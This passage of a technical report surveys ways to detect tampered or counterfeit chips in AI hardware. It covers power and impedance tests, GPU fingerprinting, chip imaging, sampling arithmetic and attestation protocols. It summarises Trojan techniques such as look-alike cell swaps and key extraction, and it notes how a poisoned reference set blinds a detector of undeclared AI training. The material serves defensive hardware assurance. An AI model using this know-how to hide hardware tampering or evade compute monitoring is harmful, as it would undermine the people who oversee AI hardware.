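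An accelerator would be much harder to test this way. The XMEGA uses a small fraction of a watt, while an H100 can use 700 watts and has 80 billion transistors. The Cornell researchers controlled the microcontroller's clock and started each recording at the same point in the task. A GPU changes its own clock speed and voltage as it heats up and runs thousands of calculations at once, so two recordings would not line up as well. A small Trojan would also be hard to notice, since the HAMLOCK Trojan added only 0.01 per cent to the power use of the largest simulated accelerator. The method seems much more promising for the microcontrollers in a robot's joints or on a server's control card.

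A buyer would also need to train a new model for each type of chip and test program, and often retrain it after a firmware update. This is probably manageable for a company that buys thousands of one microcontroller, but a repair shop that handles a few of each type would have trouble collecting enough good examples.

#### Finding a Trojan before it activates

A Trojan may draw a little power while it waits for its trigger. Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, tried to detect Trojans at that stage. They used public recordings of a programmable chip running an encryption circuit or a simple communication circuit. The recordings covered clean circuits and six Trojans that took up between 0.29 and 4.46 per cent of the original circuit's area.

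One detection method trains a model only on clean power recordings to predict the next reading from the previous 50. If the model's average error exceeds a threshold, the system reports a Trojan, and a still higher error indicates that the Trojan is active. Setting the alarm threshold requires some labelled examples of Trojans, which a buyer may not have.

The public data included recordings of real Trojans before activation, but Senevirathne and colleagues measured accuracy for dormant Trojans by adding random noise to clean recordings. Accuracy was 55.7 per cent with noise equal to 1 per cent of peak power and 80.2 per cent with noise at 3 per cent. They conclude that a Trojan below 3 per cent may go undetected. Random noise is a rough substitute for a real circuit, which would probably produce a more regular pattern, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for these tests. The altered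 tilt sensors in the SenTrojan experiments, whose power draw differed by about 16 per cent, would be far above the threshold, but HAMLOCK's Trojan would be far below it.

#### What goes wrong when the reference is bad

The closest experiment on a real accelerator tested whether an outside inspector could tell that a GPU's owner was secretly training an AI model. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. A detector fitted only to permitted work (answering users' requests and idling) flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training. Training changes a GPU's current far more than a small Trojan would, so this result is little evidence that the method could detect altered parts.

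The experiment is more useful as a warning about golden references. Kimpson had set the alarm threshold using 340 periods of permitted work. When he added 18 periods of training to that set, the detector missed one kind of disguised training completely, without any extra false alarms to reveal the problem. A buyer who unknowingly included a few tampered parts among the "good" ones could create the same blind spot.

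One safeguard is to test the detector from time to time with a known bad example. In another of Kimpson's tests, this exposed a broken detector immediately, because the detector flagged only 0.17 per cent of obvious training. But the check would have missed the fault in the detector spoiled by the 18 periods, which still caught more than 99 per cent of obvious training. The bad example therefore has to be about as subtle as the attack the buyer is worried about.

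#### Radio signals

Power tests usually need a wire on the chip's supply. Radio measurements can avoid this, which is useful for a finished robot in a sealed shell. *SFPF* (2026) identifies altered wireless devices by the polarisation of their signal, which is the direction in which the radio wave oscillates. Polarisation depends partly on the hardware. The method only works on devices that transmit, and a change far from the radio circuits would probably affect the polarisation less.

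Radio waves can also monitor a whole machine for later tampering, because moving or adding a part inside the case changes how the waves reflect. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes an earlier demonstration in a running server. The method compares the machine with its own earlier state, so it would not detect a part that was bad from the start.

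### The impedance of a whole board

Copper layers, regulators and capacitors carry power to every chip on a board. Their impedance, or opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. A new component connected to this network changes the impedance slightly, even when the board is off.

In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the Hermes attack, used this method to check assembled boards. They touched a probe costing about $20 to several points on each board's power network and used a laboratory instrument to measure the impedance at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz. They then calculated the distance between the impedance curves for each pair of genuine boards. A new board is suspect if its distance from the genuine ones exceeds a threshold, which can be set at the average of the distances between genuine boards plus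 three standard deviations.

| Board | Genuine boards | Other boards | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arduino Due | 5 | 5 | Three small Trojan circuits | All caught, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | All caught, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z2 | 3 | 2 | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
| MSI computer motherboard | 4 | 3 | One transistor | All caught, no false alarms |
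| Intel network card | 3 | 3 | Counterfeit cards | All caught, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 | 26 | Copies from two other makers | All caught, no false alarms |

The network cards are the most convincing case, because the researchers bought real counterfeits instead of making their own. They could also identify the fakes by plugging each card into a switched-off motherboard and measuring from the motherboard's side.

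Accuracy depends on the number of measuring points. On the Arduino Due, measuring at four points caught every altered board without a false alarm, while measuring at only one gave accuracies between 62 and 91 per cent, depending on the point. Capacitors partly isolate areas of the board from one another, so a probe in the wrong place may miss a distant change.

Genuine boards also vary. Two genuine PYNQ-Z2 boards had main chips made in the 33rd week of 2020, and a third had one from the 21st week. The third board differed from those two more than one of the boards with a recycled chip did. The MSI motherboards were all genuine, but they came from two production lines that used different transistors, and the researchers treated one line as counterfeit for the test. A buyer would therefore get a false alarm whenever the maker legitimately changed suppliers. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping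 a reference for each batch.

The samples are too small to establish a useful false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms among five genuine boards is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, a buyer would have to test about 150 genuine boards without a false alarm.

An accelerator board would be a difficult case. In simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker could hide a chip by placing it next to capacitors, and that doubling the number of capacitors made detection harder. A module that can draw 1,000 watts needs many capacitors to keep its voltage steady. The study also did not cover Trojans inside chips. A small added chip that takes its power from a data line could also escape detection, though Zhu and colleagues knew of no such attack.

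Impedance measurements at higher frequencies can show more of what is inside a package. According to *ChipletQuake* (2025), the regulator and board components dominate the impedance at low frequencies, while the chip and its package dominate at very high ones. Its method measures impedance from within the chip, so it needs circuits that a buyer can't add to most finished products. *Anti-Tamper Radio* describes work in which Mosavirik and colleagues used impedance to detect added resistors and a polished package on a programmable chip. Polishing can be a sign of re-marking.

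A buyer who has no trusted board for comparison might be able to use the board's design files instead. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) estimates the expected impedance from those files and compares it with measurements of the suspect board. The buyer then has to obtain the files and trust them.

### How to recognise a GPU

A GPU reports its own model name and serial number, but the owner can't rely on those if someone has altered its firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can also forge the GPU's activity counters. The paper proposes tests that require actual work. In one, a checker sends the GPU large random matrices to multiply, then checks the answer and the time it took. Another measures whether data is in the GPU's own fast memory. The tests are meant for monitoring how GPUs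 are used, but similar ones should expose a card with an older processor or less memory than its label states.

A GPU's layout also affects its timing, since each of its many processing units reaches some areas of memory faster than others. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured these delays on rented GPUs. The units in NVIDIA's older V100 did not split into groups. The H200's 132 units split into two groups of 66, and reaching the other group's side of memory took about 31 extra clock cycles. The newer B200 contains two pieces of silicon, and its 148 units split into two groups of 74 with a 30-cycle penalty. Random variation in a six-hour test on an RTX 5090 was only 0.09 cycles.

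This is good evidence that the test can distinguish those three models, though each was represented by one rented GPU. It is weak evidence that the test can recognise an individual GPU, because the comparison meant to show this used an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with different numbers of processing units. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier work for the stronger claim. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) distinguished GPUs of the same model by small differences in the speed of their processing units.

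Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested whether a program could recognise individual GPUs among 24 rented H200s. The program makes a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units get there, and that order forms a fingerprint. A number sent with each request changes the race, so the owner can't simply replay an old answer. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. One run identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs always did.

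The obvious use for a buyer is to check that the GPU that comes back from a repair shop is the one that went in. Someone has to record its fingerprint beforehand, because an unfamiliar fingerprint can't show whether a chip is genuine. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts or changes in temperature, all of which a GPU goes through when it is sent for repair.

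People who rent an AI model over the internet can't run their own programs on the GPU, but they may still be able to identify the GPU from the model's answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so GPUs that add numbers in a different order get slightly different results. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on these differences. When the tester had a copy of the same model, the classifier identified the type of GPU with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy. Without a copy, it did at best about three times better than guessing. It could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which use the same generation of processor.

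All of these tests examine the GPU chip and ignore most of the board. The suspicious H100 cards described on NVIDIA's forum would probably still pass as H100s if someone did move their chips from another product. A card with a tampered regulator or management controller would pass too. Alpay and Alpay say that their test does not check firmware.

### What false alarms do to a buyer's choices

Suppose a buyer receives 10,000 parts, of which 10 are bad, and has a test that catches 95 per cent of bad parts and gives false alarms on 2 per cent of good ones. The test flags

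10 × 0.95 + 9,990 × 0.02 = 9.5 + 199.8 ≈ 209 parts.

On average, fewer than 10 of the flagged parts are bad, so a flagged part has only about a 4.5 per cent chance of being bad. The test is still useful because a part that passes is about 20 times less likely to be bad than one picked at random from the original delivery. However, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the 10 bad parts passes, because the chance of catching all 10 is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

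The buyer then has to decide what to do with the 209 parts. Throwing them away is cheapest if they are $2 microcontrollers, but would waste about $6 million of good hardware if they are $30,000 accelerators. Sending them all to a laboratory would be slow and expensive, and might destroy them.

A compromise is to open only some of the flagged parts. If a laboratory opens 50 of them, it has more than a 90 per cent chance of finding a bad one, compared with about 5 per cent for 50 parts picked from the whole delivery. Finding one bad part is enough to warn the buyer that something is wrong with the supplier, even if the laboratory misses others.

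The buyer could also run a second test on the flagged parts. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, only about 13 parts would remain, 9 of them bad. In practice the mistakes are often related. A genuine part from an unusual batch might have both an odd power draw and an odd impedance, so a second electrical measurement may repeat the false alarm. An X-ray or a firmware check would be better because it provides a different kind of evidence.

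Making the test more sensitive can flag many more good parts while catching almost no more bad ones. If the Cornell detection rates held for whole devices, a buyer of the same 10,000 parts would flag about 109 at the 1 per cent setting and 509 at the 5 per cent setting. The extra 400 parts would include, on average, less than half a bad part. The more sensitive setting makes sense only if a missed bad part could do great harm and inspecting the flagged parts is cheap.

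These problems are much smaller when bad parts are common, as they often are in a fraudulent delivery. If half of 1,000 chips from a broker are fake, the test in the first example flags about 485, of which about 475 are fake. Screening is therefore much better at catching a dishonest seller who mixes fakes into every box than at catching a saboteur who alters one part in a thousand.

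## What can be learned by opening a chip?

An inspector who opens a chip can look at its circuits directly, instead of inferring what it contains from external tests of its power draw, speed or outline.

Checking a suspected counterfeit can be fairly quick. The inspector dissolves the plastic package with acid and checks whether the silicon inside is the right type. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware designer Andrew Huang describes opening microSD cards after a batch of products failed. The cards all carried the same Kingston label, but the chips inside varied greatly, and he suspected that some came from unauthorised production runs. Finding a hardware Trojan takes much longer, because the inspector must check every small block of circuitry against a trusted design.

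### How a laboratory inspects a chip

*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on working out a chip's circuit from the finished product. The laboratory first removes the package, with acid if it is plastic or with a milling machine if a metal lid covers several chips. It often then sacrifices one chip, cutting through it to learn how thick each layer is and what it contains.

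The laboratory strips a second chip one layer at a time by etching, polishing or firing ions at it. The surface has to stay flat, and the technician has to stop before damaging the next layer. After each step, a scanning electron microscope images the surface. Each image covers a tiny area, so software joins thousands of overlapping images, then lines up the layers. It then identifies the transistors and wires, and can rebuild a full list of the chip's logic gates and their connections.

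An inspector who has the design file can skip much of this work. The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, under the wiring, so the laboratory can remove silicon from the back and image only that layer. Software then compares each block of transistors with the corresponding block in the file. This method doesn't show the wiring, so it would probably miss the attack that makes multipliers age faster by swapping their input wires.

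Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it because electrons barely penetrate the material, as the physicist Mirko Holler explains in the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The microscope images only the surface, so inspectors have to remove whatever covers the part they want to see. The inspected chip can therefore serve only as a sample of the chips the buyer will use.

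Only the designer and the foundry normally hold the design file. A buyer without it could open two chips and compare them, which might expose a substitute among genuine chips but not a change that both share.

Even with the file, the comparison can't find a Trojan that an insider put into the design itself. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) address that case in *ADVERSARIAL* by searching a design for unusual connections before manufacture. The largest design they tested had 9.87 million nodes, while large modern chips can contain tens of billions of gates.

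### Forty hidden changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the main public test of comparing chips with their design files. The researchers used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, or nodes, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning smaller transistors. Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the researchers had both the chips and the files.

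Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the chips' design files. If he deleted a block from a file, the chip appeared to contain an extra block. He made ten changes to each file, and his colleagues had to find them without knowing what or where they were.

The changes involved standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that do simple jobs such as combining two signals. A foundry offers a library of several hundred types, and designers build most of a chip's logic from them. In each file, four changes imitated replacing filler (blocks that occupy unused space) with a logic cell, and six imitated replacing one logic cell with another.

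The software checked for the two kinds of change in different ways. Logic cells contain vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above and show up as bright dots. Filler cells have no vias, so the software looked for dots where there should be only filler. To find replacements, it compared each cell with another cell on the same chip that had the same label in the file.

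| Chip | Cells | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms among about 3.4 million cells were few enough to check by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. At 28 nm, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

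This is good evidence that the method can find added circuitry, such as the extra gates that HAMLOCK needs. A Trojan made by replacing cells usually replaces several, and the inspector only has to notice one. If each of three replaced cells had an independent 50% chance of escaping notice, all three would escape one time in eight. But Puschner and colleagues placed their changes at random, and a real attacker would choose the cells that are hardest to tell apart.

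### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the same images to find out which cells those are. They averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise. They then compared via positions in every pair of types with the same width but different functions, since cells of different widths would not fit in each other's places.

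The similarity score is the share of vias that line up. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 12/16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the vias give no way to tell the cells apart.

| Cell library | Average similarity | Pairs scoring 1 | What those pairs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | Closest pairs score 0.97 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
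| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Four of buffer and inverter, one of XOR and XNOR |

The two cells in each perfect pair give opposite outputs for the same inputs. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged, while an inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. Swapping one cell for the other inverts a signal in the circuit without adding a transistor block or moving a wire.

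To show what this could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version made the privilege check always succeed, so any program could read protected memory. They simulated the designs but did not manufacture them. The claim that the change is invisible is stronger for the 28 nm version, because their comparison found no perfect pair in the 65 nm library. The Trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried to read protected memory would expose it.

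The new method found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 study, including the three at 28 nm that the first team had missed. The images were the same, so better software alone was enough to find those three. The method also cut false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright blemishes for vias. The paper says that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but its own figures show that they fell on only two.

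Better software can't distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. In tests at 28 nm, Dorschel and colleagues' method missed most swaps of the five perfect pairs. Puschner and colleagues had hoped that cleaner images and better algorithms would solve the problem at smaller sizes. The 2026 results suggest that these improvements would catch a careless attacker but not one who has studied the cell library.

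Smaller features make the images noisier, and a given speck of dust covers more cells. The cells themselves may also become more alike, because a tighter layout leaves less freedom in where to put vias. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will continue to become more alike at more advanced nodes. The evidence is weak, since they had one library per node and only the 28 nm library was clearly worse, while the 40 nm library had fewer highly similar pairs of cells than the two older ones.

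#### What designers can do

The defence with the least overhead is to avoid the look-alike cells. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five perfect 28 nm pairs. The chip became 0.013 per cent larger and 0.047 per cent slower, and used 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker at the foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

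Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cell types share a via pattern. They recommend that designers protect the files they send to the foundry against alteration and keep a record of every change. Only designers and foundries can take these steps. A buyer can't change the cells in a finished chip and would need the designer's cooperation even to learn which ones it contains.

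A foundry could also leave the cells alone and change only the doping, the impurities that control how a transistor conducts. Huang lists electron microscopy among the methods that would miss this. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 study that made doping visible with an electron microscope, but they expect that getting good images of this kind across a whole chip would be expensive. The same technique might tell apart some of the look-alike cells.

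### How many chips to open

If an attacker changes the design file or the masks at the foundry, every chip made from them carries the Trojan. Opening one chip can then be enough if the inspection can detect the change. A laboratory needs a few, though, because a mistake while stripping a layer can't be undone. It should also take chips from different production batches, since a dishonest foundry could use altered masks for only some batches.

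Sampling works much less well when someone has swapped a few chips in transit. If a buyer receives N chips, K of them altered, and opens n at random, the chance of missing every altered chip is roughly

(1 − n/N)^K.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are altered. Opening 295 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip, because the chance of missing them all is about (1 − 0.0295)^100, or 5 per cent. This assumes that inspection detects every altered chip that is opened. The last column of the table assumes that it misses half.

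| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chips to open for a 95% chance, perfect inspection | Chips to open for a 95% chance, inspection that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 295 | About 590 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 5,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | Not possible |

If the altered chips use look-alike cells that the inspection always misses, no sample is large enough.

Even the smallest of these numbers, 295 accelerators, would cost almost $9 million at $30,000 each. Imaging them all would take one microscope more than a year at 36 hours per chip, which is how long the tiny 28 nm chip took.

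The results also depend on which chips are opened. A designer who opens chips straight from the factory cannot detect a swap made later, during shipping. Opening chips from one customer's delivery is little help in checking another's if the attacker targets particular customers, as the NSA did.

### Current accelerators

Nobody seems to have publicly reported imaging a whole current accelerator and comparing it with its design file. Most published work covers chips made on 180 to 28 nm processes, which were introduced between 1999 and 2010. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on FinFETs, the later fin-shaped transistors used in the H100, and none on gate-all-around transistors, which chip makers introduced around 2022. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current nodes.

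The Red Team study inspected 0.96 square millimetres of its 28 nm chip, while the H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres. At the same speed and magnification, imaging one layer of an H100 would take roughly three and a half years. The H100's smaller features would need higher magnification, which would take even longer, though a faster microscope or several working at once would shorten the time.

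False alarms would also grow with the number of cells, reaching about 245,000 for a billion cells at the 28 nm chip's rate. An inspector could check only the most sensitive areas, such as the root of trust, but would then miss a Trojan in the arithmetic units.

Progress is slow partly because researchers can rarely share their material. Software trained to read one chip often does badly on another, and legal restrictions stop laboratories from publishing images of commercial chips. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) examines how organisations could train a shared model without handing over their images. Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main results behind all 30 sets of tools and data that researchers had released, and succeeded with seven.

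More may be possible than the public record shows. Karadağ and colleagues note that the equipment costs millions of dollars and that its practical users are mostly in national security and supply-chain assurance, where people publish little. A large chip company also has its own design files and can afford to open some of its products. Many of the microcontrollers in robot joints and control cards use older processes, so published methods should work better on them than on accelerators, if the microcontrollers' makers cooperate.

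### Looking inside without destroying the chip

X-ray ptychography can image a chip with its layers in place. In 2024 the group at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used it to map part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nm, but they had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which better X-ray sources could in theory reduce to one hour (Fattaruso, *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*).

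The group had earlier built an instrument that does not need a cut-out sample, and used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. That would leave the chip in one piece, but Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale inspection. The X-rays can also damage the chip, so the group is looking for ways to use a lower dose.

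Laboratory X-ray machines are improving but reveal less than synchrotrons. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours with the previous detector. If that volume were 10 micrometres deep, it would cover 120 square micrometres, about the area of HAMLOCK's three-neuron Trojan. Such a machine might be able to examine a suspicious spot on an older chip but could not search a whole accelerator.

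Infrared imaging covers a whole chip quickly but can't show individual gates. Huang proposes combining it with a self-test in which the chip calculates a checksum from its own internal state. To fake the right checksum, a Trojan would need extra circuitry to track that state. If the test covers enough of the state, this circuitry becomes large enough for an infrared camera to detect. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nm, based on a rough calculation rather than an experiment.

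Infrared imaging can already rule out some hidden additions. On his blog, bunniestudios, Huang explains that even a basic home setup is enough to count a chip's memory blocks, which are far larger than the finest detail the camera can see. An owner of the Baochip-1x can check the count against its public logic design. The owner of a closed chip would not know how many blocks to expect.

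## How can a part prove what it is?

A buyer can check that a chip is genuine without opening it if the chip contains a secret that only a genuine chip could have. The secret can be a cryptographic key, because a chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. A serial number doesn't work, because anyone who reads it can copy it onto another part.

### Challenge and response

The method uses a pair of keys. The part keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. The public key can check those signatures but can't produce them, so the maker can give it to anyone. The verifier, usually a program on the host computer or a remote server, sends the part a random number called the challenge. The part returns

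signature = Sign(private key, challenge + firmware measurements),

and the verifier checks the signature with the public key.

The challenge has to be new each time, or a fake part could replay an answer recorded from a genuine one. A typical challenge is 32 bytes long, which allows 2^256, or about 10^77, different values. An attacker with a billion recorded answers would have about one chance in 10^68 of holding the right one. Even with a new challenge, a fake part could relay it to a genuine part elsewhere and pass back the answer.

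The verifier also needs to know that the public key belongs to a genuine part, so the maker issues a certificate, a file that contains the part's public key and carries the maker's signature. Large makers use a chain of certificates. They sign each product line's certificate with a root key, which they guard closely and seldom use, and sign each part's certificate with the product line's key. The verifier only needs a trusted copy of the root certificate. It can also check with the maker whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, for example because a key leaked.

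The firmware measurements are hashes, which are short numbers calculated from files. Changing even one bit of a file gives a completely different hash. As the part starts up, each stage of its firmware calculates the hash of the next stage before running it. The verifier compares the signed hashes with reference values that the maker has published for that firmware version. The maker can share this golden reference freely, unlike the design file of a chip. The comparison is reliable only if the code that runs first hasn't been altered, so makers put that code in memory that nobody can rewrite.

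### Where the key is kept

One option is a secure element, a small separate chip that stores keys and signs messages. The TPM in a server works this way. A maker can add one to almost any board, but an attacker can unsolder the chip and move it to another board, or put an interposer between it and the processor.

Cheap chips that store keys may protect them badly. *Hello Again*, a 2026 paper, examines flash memory chips that use a secret key to protect a counter, so that a laptop can detect when someone restores old data. The researchers found a way to extract the key from chips made by Winbond, and built an interposer to attack a laptop through such weaknesses. They also found a flaw in how AMD systems use these chips, which an attacker can exploit even if the chip is sound.

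A maker can instead store the key inside the processor, in fuses that the factory sets permanently. Nobody can then move the key without moving the processor. But the factory has to handle the secret, and a flaw in the processor can still expose it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's "Milan" EPYC server processors. The attack extracted the secret seed from which the processor derives the key that signs its attestation reports. Anyone who has that seed can presumably sign false reports for any firmware version, including a fully updated one.

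The third option is to derive the key from manufacturing variation. In ordinary SRAM, each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the value it usually takes depends on tiny differences between its transistors. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physical unclonable function (PUF). The chip can recreate its key at each start-up without storing it.

Some cells settle differently from one start-up to the next, so the chip has to correct errors. In a common scheme, the factory reads the pattern R once, chooses a key K, and stores

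helper data = R ⊕ Encode(K),

where ⊕ flips each bit of one string wherever the other has a 1, and Encode adds redundancy. At the next start-up the pattern is R′, which differs from R in a few places, and the chip calculates

K = Decode(helper data ⊕ R′).

The code needs a lot of redundancy. If 5 per cent of cells change and the code repeats each key bit five times, a majority vote gets a bit wrong about 0.12 per cent of the time, and a 256-bit key comes out wrong at about one start-up in four. Real designs use stronger codes than this.

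In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of security for brain implants, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) consider such "inborn" keys stronger than keys installed at the factory, because nobody has to record the secret during production. But the factory still has to certify the matching public key, so a dishonest worker who could submit a fake chip for certification would get a valid certificate with either kind of key.

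### SPDM and Caliptra

Parts from different makers need a common protocol for checking each other's identity and firmware. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by the industry standards group DMTF, provides one. The requester, such as a server's main processor, and the responder, such as a GPU, first agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. The responder sends its certificates, then signs the requester's challenge together with a record of their messages so far, which lets the requester detect whether any earlier message was altered. The requester can then ask for the firmware measurements.

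*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that the SPDM standard lets a requester ask for measurements before authenticating the device, but discourages this because the request clears the message record on which the challenge depends. SPDM also lets both ends authenticate each other, and since version 1.2 the standard has advised them to do so while setting up an encrypted session. Version 1.4, from 2025, adds signature methods that should resist quantum computers.

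SPDM adds little overhead. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, added SPDM to simulated devices and found that it took tens of milliseconds at start-up. Encrypting a simulated hard drive's traffic slowed some kinds of work, but the slowdown was negligible for a mixture of random reads and writes.

SPDM defines the messages but not the hardware that answers them. Caliptra is an open design for that hardware, a root of trust that a chip maker builds into a processor. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it through the Open Compute Project in 2022. The circuit design and firmware are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Version 1.0 came out in 2024, and version 2 adds quantum-resistant signatures.

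At power-on, Caliptra's fixed code checks the signature on its firmware, calculates the firmware's hash and mixes that hash with a secret from the fuses to derive a new key. Different firmware therefore gets a different key and can't sign as the original. In case someone copied the secret at the factory, the owner can add a random value to the fuses after delivery, and the chip derives a further identity from both secrets. A thief with only the factory secret can't reproduce that identity.

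Caliptra's design is public, but it doesn't cover the rest of the processor, and a foundry could still alter the circuit during manufacture. It is also hard to tell from public documents which accelerators on sale contain Caliptra. The Open Compute Project's draft only recommends attestation, so a buyer can't assume that an accelerator module will answer a challenge.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests itself

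NVIDIA added attestation to its data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode in which the CPU and GPU protect a customer's program and data from whoever runs the server. NVIDIA has published little about how this works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU.

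Each GPU has a private identity key in its fuses, which only a security processor inside the GPU can read. When the GPU starts, each security component checks the signature on the next component's firmware. On some boards, a separate chip made by Microchip starts this sequence. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports.

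The verifier runs on the CPU, inside a protected virtual machine. It gets two certificates from the GPU, for the attestation key and the identity key, and three more from NVIDIA's driver, the last of which is NVIDIA's root certificate. Because a compromised driver could supply a false root, the verifier uses its own copy instead. It then checks every signature in the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether any certificate has been revoked.

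The verifier only then requests the report, which contains 64 records with hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings. It downloads the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA, checks the signatures on the reference files too, and compares each record with its reference value. If any record doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in its expected state. If they all match, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

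This protects thoroughly against altered firmware and against swapping the GPU for an impostor. However, Gu and colleagues could not inspect the closed parts. They scanned the 16-megabyte region through which the host controls the GPU and found that confidential mode hid nearly everything, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented all of them. Some information about commands also travelled unencrypted between the CPU and GPU. These findings concern the privacy of a customer's work more than the identity of the GPU.

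NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs extend the scheme by encrypting the links between GPUs as well as the link to the host, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The customer's verifier checks reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after those checks succeed.

### Processors that check each other

Many servers have two or more CPUs. One of them, the boot processor, loads the operating system and then starts the others, which get the same privileges. Ordinary secure boot checks the firmware but not the other processors. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol for checking them too.

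In this threat model, an attacker opens the server after it leaves the factory, while it is in transit or in use. The attacker might replace a secondary processor with a malicious one, or put an interposer on the line that carries the wake-up signal and change the memory address in that signal so that the secondary processor runs the attacker's code.

In PA-Boot, the maker issues a certificate for each processor and stores it in ordinary flash memory on the board. The hash of the maker's root certificate is in read-only memory inside each processor. At start-up, each processor checks the root certificate against that hash, then uses the root certificate to check the other processor's certificate. An attacker can rewrite the flash but not the hash, so altered certificates fail these checks.

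The secondary processor then encrypts a random number with the boot processor's public key and sends it. The boot processor decrypts the number, adds a random number of its own, and sends both back encrypted with the secondary processor's public key. The secondary processor can return the boot processor's number only if it has the private key that matches its certificate. The two processors also exchange temporary public keys, which each uses to calculate the same session key for protecting later messages. If any check fails, the server stops booting.

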